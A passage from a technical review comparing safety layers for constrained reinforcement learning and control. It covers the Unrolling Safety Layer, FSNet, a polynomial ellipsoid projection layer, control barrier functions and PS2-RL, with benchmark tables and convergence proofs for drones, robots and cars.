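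| Two-legged walker | 56.7; 9.8 | 57.1; 9.9 | 33.8; 3.4 | 42.6; 4.4 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9; 23.9 | 15.7; 8.7 | 6.1; 2.1 | 10.1; 3.3 |
| Drone | 19.6; 1.7 | 17.4; 1.1 | 17.5; 1.0 | 17.0; 1.1 |

The unrolled correction earned more reward than the Lagrangian method in 34 of the 45 combinations, but the Lagrangian method had the lower cost in 42. The three exceptions all involved the drone. The correction had a lower cost than the unconstrained policy in only 30 combinations. With two seeds, small differences could be due to chance, but the Lagrangian method's lower cost is too consistent for that.

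Zhao and colleagues conclude that the Unrolling Safety Layer earns satisfactory rewards but learns only "mediocre safe policies". They single out chasing moving targets, where the layer had a higher cost than the unconstrained policy for six of the nine robots.

Zhao and colleagues seem to have tested the method without its penalty stage. Their settings list 20 correction steps of 0.05 but no penalty weight, and their description covers only the gradient correction. This makes their version comparable to the correction alone on SpeedLimit. In both results, the policy without a penalty keeps proposing actions that earn reward but break the limit, and the correction often cannot repair them. For the walker, the reward and cost were both within 2% of the unconstrained policy's, so the correction seems to have had little effect.

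The Lagrangian method often gained safety by sacrificing task performance. When the four-legged robot chased targets, the Lagrangian method's reward was −0.36, compared with 1.38 for the correction and 1.35 without constraints. The method's constraint cost was 2.5, much lower than the correction's 8.1 but still well above the target of zero.

Zhao and colleagues draw inconsistent conclusions about the two correction methods, the Unrolling Safety Layer and Dalal and colleagues' layer. They first state that these methods reduce cost better than the Lagrangian methods but lose some reward. Later, they compare the methods on four selected tests and rank the Lagrangian methods safest and the correction methods last. The full results support the later ranking for the Unrolling Safety Layer.

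Treating the two correction methods as one group may cause some of the confusion. In the table's task, Dalal and colleagues' layer had the lowest cost of all eight methods for the three-joint arm, at 0.5, but its cost for the four-legged robot was 46, almost six times the unconstrained policy's. Averaging over the group hides this difference and how little the unrolled correction changed in many tests.

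### Driving through an intersection

*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) provides a newer comparison. In its simulations, a car has to cross an intersection without traffic lights by choosing its acceleration and steering. The paper lists 20 correction steps and a penalty weight of 5 for the Unrolling Safety Layer, so this test seems to have kept both stages.

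The cost also differs from the one in the earlier experiments. It rises as the car approaches another vehicle or the edge of the road, so the critic receives a signal before a collision. The table shows the percentages of drives that succeeded, ran out of time or ended in a violation such as a collision, averaged over three training runs. The last row shows the framework's own method.

| Method | Normal traffic: success | Timeout | Violation | Dense left turn: success | Timeout | Violation |
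|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 75.4 | 3.5 | 21.1 | 61.3 | 3.3 | 35.3 |
| Dalal and colleagues' layer | 77.3 | 0.2 | 22.5 | 63.3 | 0.6 | 36.1 |
| Recovery RL | 43.0 | 42.0 | 15.0 | 36.9 | 47.3 | 15.8 |
| Lagrangian | 74.5 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 67.8 | 9.4 | 23.1 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 64.4 | 22.1 | 13.6 | 56.1 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 88.5 | 0.0 | 11.5 | 81.6 | 1.9 | 16.5 |
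| Risk-sensitive method | 92.3 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 86.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

The Unrolling Safety Layer had the highest success rate of the earlier methods in both conditions, but in normal traffic it was hardly safer than the Lagrangian method. Its violation rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, more than the difference between the two methods' violation rates. Its higher success rate came almost entirely from avoiding timeouts, because the Lagrangian car often waited too long to cross.

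In dense traffic, the layer's violation rate was 6.6 points lower than the Lagrangian method's, but its standard deviation was 6.3 points. Three runs are too few to be confident about a difference of that size. Recovery RL had slightly fewer violations than the layer but failed to finish almost half of its drives.

These results favour the full two-stage method more than GUARD's do, but the method is still far from enforcing a hard constraint. In normal traffic, about one drive in nine ended in a violation.

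The framework's own method had less than half as many violations as the Unrolling Safety Layer in both conditions. It trains the policy to give extra weight to bad outcomes, then corrects the policy's actions using constraints based on a model of the car's motion. Without that correction, it succeeded in 89.4% of drives in normal traffic and had violations in 10.1%, close to the layer's figures. Most of its safety advantage over the layer therefore came from the correction.

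That correction helped only because it became less strict when the policy was confident. With fixed strictness, the violation rate was about the same (4.6%), but the car succeeded in only 9.2% of drives and ran out of time in 86.2%. SAGE's robots also completed fewer tasks when an exact correction was their only protection.

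## Whether the returned action satisfies the stated constraint

Some of the violations at the intersection may have happened because the layer returned an action that broke its written constraint. Whether this can happen depends only on the optimisation. If we assume the constraint is correct as written, even when it contains a learned cost critic, what do K optimisation steps guarantee about the returned action?

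### How gradient steps fail on a learned function

Each step follows the local slope of the violation, which may not lead to the feasible set. Suppose a drone's action is a single steering value a between −1 (hard left) and 1 (hard right). Two trees stand ahead, the gap between them is too narrow to fly through, and a wall blocks everything further right. The cost critic assigns a cost of 0.9 to steering at the right-hand tree (a = 0.6), 0.3 to the gap (a = 0.22) and 0.9 to the left-hand tree (a = −0.1). The cost falls below the threshold of 0.1 only when a is less than −0.5.

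Starting just left of 0.6, the Unrolling Safety Layer moves the action into the gap in steps of 0.05. Once the action passes 0.22, the slope reverses, and the action moves back and forth across the dip until the steps run out. Ordinary gradient descent would settle at 0.22. Both results violate the constraint, and adding more steps would not make either feasible.

Learned critics often have this kind of shape. In *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-functions*, Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024) plotted the reward critic against the action for simulated robots with some unsafe ranges of action, and found several peaks. On one task, an actor trained with TD3 settled on a lower peak. They did not study cost critics, but a cost critic for such a robot would probably be uneven too, because the same unsafe ranges separate the safe ones.

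A critic can also be flat, with about the same estimated cost across a wide range of actions, if every action in that range makes a crash inevitable. Ordinary gradient descent then barely changes the action, while normalised steps remain full size and the critic's small errors determine their direction.

Steps can also be too long. Nguyen and Donti varied the size of DC3's correction steps on 2,000 test problems. With a step size of 10⁻⁷, the average inequality violation was 0.024, and 5,000 steps reduced it only to 0.010. At 10⁻³ the violation was zero to three decimal places, but at 10⁻² it grew to about 10³⁰. Normalised steps cannot diverge this quickly because their length is fixed.

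With many constraints, there may be no good step size. *Only Project Once* (2026) describes an engineering design problem in which each constraint passes through a ReLU function. At the end of the correction, 95.6% of the constraints' gradients were exactly zero, and the rest spanned about 35 orders of magnitude. Zero gradients are also a problem because they don't indicate whether the next step will violate a constraint that is currently satisfied.

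### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition

FSNet, Nguyen and Donti's network from 2025, comes with a theorem that states when such steps succeed. Let φ(a) be the sum of the squared constraint violations, which is zero exactly when a is feasible. FSNet starts at the network's output, a₀ = â, and repeats

a_{k+1} = a_k − η∇φ(a_k).

The training loss is f(a_K) + (w/2)‖â − a_K‖², where f is the objective to minimise and w is a fixed weight.

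The theorem makes two main assumptions. The first is smoothness: the gradient of φ changes by at most L per unit of distance. The second is the *Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition*, which requires a positive number μ such that, at every point,

‖∇φ(a)‖² ≥ 2μ(φ(a) − φ*).

Here φ* is the smallest possible value of φ, which is zero if a feasible action exists. The condition means that the slope can be small only where the violation is close to its minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace it to a 1963 paper by Boris Polyak and note that it does not require convexity. The example of the gap between the trees does not meet the condition. At a = 0.22 the slope is zero but the squared violation is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, so no positive μ satisfies the inequality.

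The proof takes two lines. With a step size of 1/L, smoothness guarantees

φ(a_{k+1}) ≤ φ(a_k) − ‖∇φ(a_k)‖²/(2L).

Replacing the squared gradient with its lower bound, and setting φ* to zero, gives

φ(a_{k+1}) ≤ (1 − μ/L) φ(a_k).

Each step therefore multiplies the squared violation by at most ρ = 1 − μ/L, and K steps multiply it by at most ρ^K.

Suppose the two motors' powers may sum to at most 1 and the first motor also has its own limit of 0.5. Then L is about 5.24 and μ about 0.76, so the theorem guarantees that φ falls by at least 14.6% per step. The proposal (1.5, 0.5) exceeds both limits by 1, which makes φ equal to 2 and guarantees that it is at most 0.41 after ten steps. The actual steps reduce φ much faster. The shared limit is satisfied after one step, and after ten the first motor exceeds its own limit by just 0.003.

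### When the condition holds

*HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) shows that the condition holds if the gradients of the violated constraints are always linearly independent by at least a fixed positive margin. This test fails when two violated constraints pull the action in opposite directions. It also fails at any point that violates more constraints than the action has components, although the condition may still hold there.

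For a single cost critic, the condition requires the slope of Q_c to be at least √(μ/2) at every infeasible action, so the critic cannot have dips or flat stretches above the threshold. Training does not ensure this, and checking it would mean searching every action in every state.

The theorem would not cover the Unrolling Safety Layer even with a well-shaped critic. The layer descends the excess itself instead of its square, so the slope jumps at the threshold, and its steps have a fixed length regardless of the slope. Such steps can at least cross the boundary, as they did in the two-motor example.

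Some methods have weaker guarantees that apply only near the feasible set. *DiffSlack* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) corrects a planned vehicle path subject to 200 nonlinear constraints by repeatedly solving a linear approximation of the constraints. The convergence result holds only if the first guess is close enough to the feasible set, so they train the network with ordinary penalties before switching on the correction.

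### A small violation is still a violation

Like plain gradient descent in the two-motor example, FSNet is guaranteed to reach a feasible action only in the limit of infinitely many steps. After any finite number of steps, its theorem guarantees only that any violation is small, so the returned action may still violate the hard constraint.

*HardNet++* has a similar theorem for a different kind of step, but in its experiment some constraint violations remained even after the layer took 500 steps. The network planned ten moves for a wheeled robot that had to drive around an obstacle, a problem with 50 variables and 80 constraints. Over 100 starting positions, the average violation of the obstacle constraint was about 0.00004, but the largest was 0.0057. The largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058.

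A designer can sometimes remove the remaining violation by giving the layer a stricter limit. In the earlier two-motor example, each step halved the violation of the shared limit. If the layer uses a limit of 0.99 instead of 1, the proposal (1, 0.85) initially exceeds it by 0.86. Seven steps reduce this excess to less than 0.007, so the total is below 0.997 and satisfies the real limit. The designer has to know how large the first violation can be and how quickly it shrinks, and at least one action must still satisfy the stricter limit.

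For quadratic programmes, software can check whether K steps are accurate enough for every problem in a family, such as those for all the states in a given region. *Verification of First-Order Methods for Parametric Quadratic Optimization* (2024) describes such a check, and *FOMTools* (2026) automates checks of this kind. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard in general, so the time needed can grow very quickly with problem size. *FOMTools* therefore also offers a probabilistic check, which bounds the chance that the solver misses its tolerance on problems drawn from a given distribution.

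Training the steps themselves gives a weaker guarantee. *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) requires each trained layer to make progress towards a solution, but proves only that it does so with a certain probability. The resulting guarantee is for near-feasibility.

### Training with a finite number of steps

Stopping after K steps also affects training. The loss that Nguyen and Donti would like to minimise uses the point that infinitely many steps would reach, but the computer can only use the point after K steps. They prove that after T training updates, at least one update has an expected gradient of the ideal loss no larger than a constant times

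T^(−1/4) + ρ^K.

The first term shrinks with more training. The second, the bias from stopping early, shrinks geometrically with depth. The result also assumes that the derivatives of the network and the correction stay bounded. It shows that training approaches a stationary point of the loss, which need not give the best network.

Nguyen and Donti also ran up to 50 correction steps and varied how many of them, starting from the first, they backpropagated through during training. With none, the average objective was 14%, 37% and 181% worse than the optimum on three families of problems. With ten, it was 0.015%, 0.032% and 0.14% worse, about the same as with all 50. Constraint violations were tiny in every case. Running the correction steps when the network is used therefore makes the output feasible, and backpropagating through them during training brings the objective close to the optimum.

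### What FSNet achieved

The tests used 2,000 problems in each family, each with 100 variables, and three training runs. The violations in the table are summed over all of a problem's constraints, and the gap is how much worse the objective was than a conventional solver's.

| Problem family | Equation error, mean | Inequality violation, mean | Inequality violation, largest | Gap, mean | Gap, largest |
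|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, linear constraints | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.015% | 0.038% |
| Convex, quadratic constraints | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.035% | 0.36% |
| Convex, cone constraints | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| Non-convex version of the first | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.15% | 8.9% |
| Non-convex version of the second | 9.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | −0.67% | 8.8% |

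A negative gap means that FSNet found a better solution than the conventional solver, which can miss the best solution on non-convex problems. On the non-convex version of the third family, violations were again small, but the average gap was −2,300%, probably because some objectives were close to zero.

These violations are thousands of times smaller than those of the learned alternatives. On the convex families, a network trained with a fixed penalty had average inequality violations between 0.015 and 0.031, and DC3's were between 0.029 and 0.133. FSNet's results barely changed when Nguyen and Donti varied the weight w from 0 to 50.

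The experiments used L-BFGS instead of the theorem's plain gradient steps. L-BFGS estimates the curvature of φ from earlier steps, and a line search shortens any step that fails to reduce the violation enough. This protects against overshooting but takes time. When solving the 2,000 problems with linear constraints one by one, FSNet took 90 milliseconds per problem, compared with 70 for the conventional solver. On the other families, FSNet was faster even one problem at a time. With convex quadratic constraints, for example, it took 91 milliseconds per problem, compared with 559 for the solver. Its advantage was larger when it solved many problems together, but a controller usually chooses one action at a time.

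These are also optimisation problems rather than reinforcement learning tasks. The network received exact formulas for the objective and constraints, and did not have to act in a changing environment or learn a cost from experience. The results show that unrolled steps can bring violations close to zero when the formulas are known, but they do not test those steps on a learned critic, which can have dips and plateaus.

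The method can fail when there are many constraints, even if their formulas are known. *Only Project Once* reports that FSNet performed poorly on a power-grid problem with 128 outputs and 576 constraints. It suggests that a single total violation is a poor guide when it combines so many constraints in different units. When Nguyen and Donti tested FSNet on a power grid, they switched to a method that uses each constraint's gradient separately.

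### Starting inside the feasible set

The polynomial layer that Findeisen and colleagues published in November 2026 avoids the remaining violation by starting at the centre of a known ellipsoid and never leaving it. If the centre is c, the feasible actions are those with

g(a) = (a − c)ᵀM(a − c) ≤ 1,

where the matrix M describes the ellipsoid's shape. The number √g(â) measures how far out the proposal is: 0 at the centre, 1 on the boundary and 2 at twice that distance from the centre.

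Each block takes one gradient step on

½‖a − â‖² + (m/k) g(a)^k.

The second term is a penalty with weight m. Since g is less than 1 inside the ellipsoid, a high power k makes the penalty tiny in the interior but very steep near the boundary. Findeisen and colleagues increase k by one at each block.

Schlor, Iannelli and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A polynomial-based QCQP solver for encrypted optimization* to solve constrained problems on encrypted data, where a computer can add and multiply but cannot easily compare two numbers. They proved that the steps stay feasible and approach the best solution, but the penalty weight they needed was hard to calculate, and they gave no general speed of convergence. For projection, Findeisen and colleagues supply a penalty weight that can be calculated and a speed of convergence.

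Their rule for the weight and the step size η is

m ≥ max(0, √g(â) − 1) / (2λ_min),

η ≤ 1 / (1 + (4k − 2) m λ_max),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M. A computer can evaluate both before it takes the first step. If the proposal is feasible, the smallest allowed weight is zero and the largest allowed step is 1, so the first block returns the proposal unchanged.

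### Why every block is feasible

The proof starts by stretching the space so that the ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1. Let r be the current action's distance from the centre in the stretched space. After one step, the new distance is at most

(1 − η) r − 2η m λ_min r^(2k−1) + η √g(â).

The limit on η ensures that this expression never decreases as r grows from 0 to 1, so the worst case is an action on the boundary, r = 1. There it equals

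1 + η(√g(â) − 1 − 2mλ_min),

and the rule for m makes the bracket zero or negative. A step from inside the ball therefore ends inside the ball. Since the first block starts at the centre, every later output is feasible too, whatever the network proposes. An untrained network gets the same guarantee as a trained one.

A second argument bounds the distance to the exact projection a*. Each step moves the action towards the minimum of the penalised objective, and inside the ellipsoid the penalty is at most m/k. If E is an upper bound on the squared distance before a step, the bound after it is

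E_new = qE + (1 − q)m/k, where q = (1 − η)/(1 + η).

The calculation starts from E = 1/λ_min, the square of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. It uses only η, m and k, so a designer can work out the bound for any depth without computing the projection.

### How slowly the layer can converge

Suppose the ellipse has half-axes of 2 and 1, and the proposal is (0, 2), directly above the centre and twice as far out as the boundary. The exact projection is (0, 1). With the smallest allowed weight and the largest allowed steps, the second component develops as follows:

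| Blocks | Second component | Distance to the projection | Guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.47 |

Every output is feasible, but after ten blocks the action still falls short by about a quarter.

The speed depends on κ = 2mλ_max. With the smallest allowed weight for an infeasible proposal, this is

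κ = (√g(â) − 1) × (longest half-axis / shortest half-axis)².

After N blocks, the bound on the squared distance shrinks like 1/N if κ is below 1, like (log N)/N if κ equals 1, and like N^(−1/κ) if κ is above 1. When κ is below 1, halving the guaranteed distance eventually takes about four times as many blocks. In the example, κ is 4 and halving it takes about 256 times as many. The bound therefore shrinks slowly for long, thin ellipsoids and distant proposals. For a sphere, the first block already returns the exact projection.

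A trained policy can avoid the slow cases by proposing actions close to the ellipse. Findeisen and colleagues collected about 740 infeasible proposals from a trained drone policy, and the median √g(â) was only 1.02. The action was on average 1.4 m/s² from the exact projection after one block and 0.1 m/s² away after ten. The average guaranteed distance fell from about 3 to 0.4. When they tested proposals at √g(â) = 1.5, the error was still falling slowly after 100 blocks.

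### The drone in the maze

The main test was a simulated drone flying through indoor mazes. The network was trained by imitation learning, without a reward, to copy a model predictive controller that had access to the map. It received 32 laser range measurements, the drone's velocity and directions from a route planner, and proposed a horizontal acceleration. Ten blocks then moved this acceleration into an ellipse of allowed values that the program calculated from the map and the drone's state.

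One version of the policy was trained with the layer in place. Its loss was the squared difference between the executed action and the expert's, plus 0.1 times the squared difference between the proposed action and the expert's. The second term was included because the layer can weaken the gradient. Another version learned to copy the expert without the layer. Each condition in the table had 108 flights, one for each combination of six unseen narrow mazes, six starting states and three training runs. Each entry gives the number of flights that reached the goal, then the number that touched a wall. The rest ran out of time.

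| Training examples | Trained with layer, layer on | Trained with layer, layer off | Trained without layer, layer on | Trained without layer, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102; 0 | 78; 6 | 60; 0 | 90; 0 |
| 20,000 | 90; 0 | 54; 0 | 102; 0 | 90; 0 |
| About 83,000 | 96; 0 | 72; 0 | 102; 0 | 102; 0 |

When data were scarce, training with the layer led to 102 arrivals, compared with 60 when the layer was added afterwards. In one maze, the policy trained without the layer stopped at a bend. It output a combination of forward and sideways acceleration that the ellipse did not allow, and the correction left almost no acceleration. The drone's view then stayed the same, so the policy output the same action again and the drone did not move. The policy trained with the layer output a different sideways acceleration, and the drone kept moving.

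With more data, training with the layer led to slightly fewer arrivals, 90 against 102 and then 96 against 102. These differences may mean little, because every count in the table is a multiple of six, which suggests that all six starting states in a maze usually led to the same outcome. The effective sample is then closer to 18 combinations of maze and training run than to 108 independent flights. Counted by combination, the first comparison is 17 against 10 and the last is 16 against 17.

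The table is also weak evidence that the layer prevents collisions, because the policy trained without it never touched a wall in these mazes. Other tests are more informative. On 72 further mazes, the policy trained on 10,000 examples without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented all of these collisions, though fewer flights reached the goal. Before any training, every flight without the layer hit a wall. No flight with the layer did, but none of them reached the goal.

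In another test, the network's parameters kept changing during the flight. About two thirds of the actions it proposed were infeasible, but every executed action satisfied the constraint to within rounding error.

### Running the layer on a small chip

A fixed number of simple operations suits cheap hardware. Findeisen and colleagues compiled an earlier version of the policy, with the same structure and safety layer, for an Arm Cortex-M4F microcontroller. It needed about 36 KiB of permanent storage and less than 5 KiB of working memory. On a laptop processor, one decision took 22 microseconds, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for the expert. They have not yet flown a real drone with it or measured whether the microcontroller meets its deadlines.

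The version used in these flights recalculates m and η for each proposal, which takes comparisons and divisions as well as additions and multiplications. A simpler version fixes m and η in advance for the most extreme proposal the network could make. Its actions are still always feasible, but its steps were so small that every test flight ran out of time.

### Comparing the two guarantees

| | FSNet's gradient steps | Polynomial layer |
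|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Any set with known, differentiable constraints | One known ellipsoid |
| Assumptions | Smoothness, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and a feasible point | Weight and step sizes that follow the rule |
| Starting point | The proposal | The centre of the ellipsoid |
| After K steps | A small violation | No violation |
| What extra depth improves | Feasibility | Closeness to the nearest feasible action |

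Some of these assumptions are easier for a designer to check than others. The polynomial layer's rule can be checked with a short calculation, whereas FSNet's condition concerns every infeasible point the steps might visit. Πnet and the learned filter of Yin and colleagues are closer to FSNet in this respect, because their outputs can also break an inequality if the solver stops early.

The polynomial layer is the better choice when a hard constraint requires actions to lie in a known ellipsoid. If the feasible set has another shape, an engineer can fit an ellipsoid inside it, but this excludes some feasible actions. Findeisen and colleagues plan to combine several overlapping ellipsoids so that fewer feasible actions are excluded.

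Other methods also start from an interior point but allow more general sets. RAYEN, as described in Wang and colleagues' survey of earlier work, moves from a known interior point towards the proposal and stops at the boundary. It handles several kinds of convex constraint. Liang and Chen (2025), in *Efficient Bisection Projection to Ensure Neural-Network Solution Feasibility*, allow any closed, bounded set with an interior. They train a second network to predict interior points, then repeatedly halve the line between such a point and the proposal, keeping one end feasible. If the predicted point is feasible, the search can stop at any time with a feasible answer.

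A learned cost critic does not provide a feasible point. The Unrolling Safety Layer could evaluate Q_c once more after its last step to check whether the action satisfies the constraint, but if the check failed, the layer would have no feasible action to return instead.

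## Whether satisfying the constraint keeps the system safe

When a safety layer returns an action that satisfies its constraint exactly, the system's safety still depends on what the constraint measures. A constraint on a learned cost critic's output can allow more risk than the designer intended, even if the critic is accurate.

### What a threshold on future cost allows

Zhang and colleagues give a rule that links the Unrolling Safety Layer's threshold δ to a planning span. The designer picks a span of T steps and a limit ε on the expected cost of any single step. If

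δ ≤ ε γ^T,

then a policy that satisfies Q_c ≤ δ keeps the expected cost of every step within the span at or below ε. To see why, suppose the expected cost at some step k within the span were above ε. That step alone would add more than εγ^k to Q_c, which is more than δ. No other step could offset it, because costs are never negative.

Zhang and colleagues state that δ = 0.1 gives a span of at least 100 steps when the cost is 0 or 1, but they do not specify ε. With γ = 0.99, the rule gives ε = 0.1/0.99^100, or about 0.27. The table shows the largest probability of a violation that the constraint permits if the only risk lies k steps ahead.

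| Steps ahead, k | Weight in Q_c, 0.99^k | Largest permitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 27% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 75% |
| 229 | 0.1001 | 99.9% |
| 230 | 0.0991 | 100% |

To limit the chance to 1% at every step up to the hundredth, δ would have to be about 0.0037.

Small risks can also add up. If every command has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, Q_c is 0.001/(1 − 0.99) = 0.1, so the policy passes the check in every state. Over 1,000 steps, or ten seconds of flight for the forest drone, the chance of at least one violation is 63%.

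Zhang and colleagues use the rule to argue that a low threshold need not make a policy too cautious. They point out that if a racing car can avoid an obstacle by slowing down 20 steps ahead, a longer span does not change its best actions. This is true when outcomes are certain. Under uncertainty, though, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the span to 458 steps but also cuts the permitted immediate risk from 10% to 1%, and the car may have to slow down to meet the lower risk limit.

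Even without randomness, the span can be too short. For example, a ship might need 600 seconds to stop and have a controller that acts once a second. A collision 600 steps ahead adds only 0.002 to Q_c, so the constraint still allows the ship to keep going. The constraint first fails 229 seconds before impact, when it is too late to stop.

### When the critic is wrong

The arithmetic above assumes an exact critic. If the critic underestimates the cost by 0.05, an action with a true Q_c of 0.15 is accepted under a threshold of 0.1.

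The correction steps can make such errors more likely to matter. Suppose every action the layer can reach has a true cost of 0.15, and the critic's errors range from −0.06 to 0.06. The layer searches for an action with an estimated cost of 0.1 or less. If it finds one, the critic underestimates that action's cost by at least 0.05.

Errors also grow when the robot visits states unlike those in its training data. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, measured this on a simulated four-legged robot. They trained a network on flat ground to predict whether the robot would fall soon. In tests with random pushes, the network rated 8% of unsafe episodes as safe on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground.

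The exact percentages are doubtful. Ju and colleagues also report false alarm rates of 6% to 7%, which together with the missed falls would imply an accuracy above 80% on both terrains, but they list 62% and 58%. The rise in missed falls is still what one would expect on unfamiliar terrain.

In their 2023 survey, Zhao and colleagues object that the Unrolling Safety Layer needs a perfect cost critic for a formal guarantee, and that it is hard to prove a critic is perfect. They list the method as having no theoretical safety guarantee. They also credit it with zero violations after training on a variety of benchmarks. This overstates the results, since Zhang and colleagues' own experiments measured a violation rate of zero on only one of six tasks.

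One response is to train the critic to overestimate future cost. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2020 method, Conservative Safety Critics, that does this and draws new actions until one passes the critic's check. This reduces the harm from underestimates, but they note that an imperfect critic still weakens the guarantee.

### States from which safety is possible

An engineer who knows the equations of motion can derive a constraint from them instead. The main tool is the *control-invariant set*, a set of states from which some sequence of allowed actions keeps the system inside the set forever. If the set contains no unsafe states, the system stays safe as long as the controller keeps it inside. Yin and colleagues' persistent-safety certificate checks a region of this kind.

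The earlier drone, flying straight at a wall, can brake at up to 6 metres per second squared, so it needs at least v²/12 metres to stop from speed v. The largest safe control-invariant set therefore contains the states in which its distance d from the wall is at least v²/12.

A constraint that only forbids touching the wall at the next step does not keep the drone in this set, because every action satisfies the constraint until the step before the collision, when no action can satisfy it.

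*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that no fixed policy can guarantee safety from a state outside the largest safe control-invariant set. If a policy could, the states it kept safe would form a control-invariant set. Adding them to the largest set would make a larger one, which is a contradiction.

### Control barrier functions

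The constraints on SAGE's robots came from control barrier functions. Such a function, h, is zero or positive inside a control-invariant set and negative outside, and the layer requires

(rate of change of h) + αh ≥ 0,

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all.

For the drone, h = d − v²/12. The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, the acceleration towards the wall. The rate of change of h is therefore −v − va/6, and the condition becomes

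a ≤ 6(αh/v − 1).

With α = 1 and a speed of 6 metres per second, the drone may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared when it is 10 metres from the wall. At 4 metres it must brake at 5 metres per second squared or more, and at 3 metres it must brake fully. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the set, so the layer always has a feasible action there.

The constraint is linear in the action, so a projection layer can enforce it. This holds for any *control-affine* system, meaning one whose rate of change is f(s) + g(s)a for known functions f and g.

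If the engineer used the distance d alone as h, its rate of change would be −v, which does not contain the acceleration. So in any given state, either every action would satisfy the condition or none would.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the largest safe control-invariant set, but the standard method stores a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a three-dimensional system needs a million values and a ten-dimensional one needs 10^20. Oh and colleagues put the practical limit at about six dimensions.

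### PS2-RL: constraints from a backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, from June 2026, avoids computing the whole set. Its method, PS2-RL, starts with a small region around a steady state, such as hovering below the ceiling. A standard linear controller provably keeps the system in this region, and a second policy steers the system there from elsewhere. The controller and this second policy together form a *backup policy*. A larger control-invariant set consists of the states from which the backup policy reaches the small region within a time T without breaking a limit.

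For the drone facing the wall, the backup policy could be full braking, and the small region could be standing still. With T = 0.5 seconds, the backup can stop the drone in time only from speeds up to 3 metres per second. The set therefore excludes states in which the drone moves at 6 metres per second, even with 100 metres of free space. Either a longer T or a better backup policy enlarges the set, but a longer T also adds constraints.

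PS2-RL therefore trains the steering policy by reinforcement learning. If the policy reaches the region in N steps without breaking a limit, it receives a reward of β^N, where β is a discount factor below 1. If it breaks a limit first, it receives nothing. The policy learns to arrive safely and also quickly, because the reward shrinks as N grows.

The main policy then trains with a projection layer at its end. In each state, the layer does the following:

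1. It simulates the backup policy from the current state.
2. It computes how a small change in the current state would alter each point on the simulated path.
3. It uses these derivatives to write a linear inequality on the current action for each safety margin along the path, and another for arrival in the small region.
4. It projects the proposal onto the actions that satisfy all the inequalities and the actuator limits.

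The backup policy's action always satisfies the inequalities, so the projection always has a solution. The layer uses a differentiable quadratic programme solver, so gradients pass through it during training.

The safety theorem holds for any policy network, including an untrained one. It assumes that the model is exact, deterministic and control-affine, that the system starts inside the backup set, and that the constraints are enforced exactly. Safety between control steps also requires the system to meet smoothness conditions and the control to be updated often enough.

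The implementation only approximates some of this. For the quadrotor, it checks the backup path at 101 points over two seconds, and the solver stops at a tolerance of 0.0005 or after 30 iterations. Here too, the returned action may therefore not satisfy the stated constraint, although the errors should be small.

### What PS2-RL achieved

The smaller test system was a simulated vehicle with three state variables and two controls, and its layer had 89 inequalities. The larger was the quadrotor from the first section, with ten state variables, four controls and 110 inequalities. Both had to follow a path that left the safe region, so neither could track it perfectly.

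The table gives the quadrotor results. Each method produced ten trained policies, and each policy flew 1,000 episodes. The position error is averaged over the policies after excluding the best and worst quarters.

| Method | Safe episodes | Position error (m) | Worst ceiling violation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 | 0.004 |
| Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 | 1.79 |
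| Constrained policy optimisation | 70.0% | 10.62 | 2.41 |
| Conventional barrier function | 100% | 3.71 | 0 |
| Switching to a backup controller | 100% | 1.99 | 0 |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 | 0 |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 | 0 |

The high penalty came close to full safety, with a worst violation of 4 millimetres. But its position error was almost twice that of PS2-RL with a learned backup, and it did not guarantee safety.

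The learned backup made a large difference because it could recover from more states. On the quadrotor, it recovered from 84% of the states relevant to the task, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%.

The researchers also separated the effect of the layer from the effect of training with it. When they removed the layer after training, no episode was safe, so the policy had come to depend on it completely. When they added the layer only after training, every episode was safe, but tracking was 41% to 45% worse than when the policy was trained with the layer.

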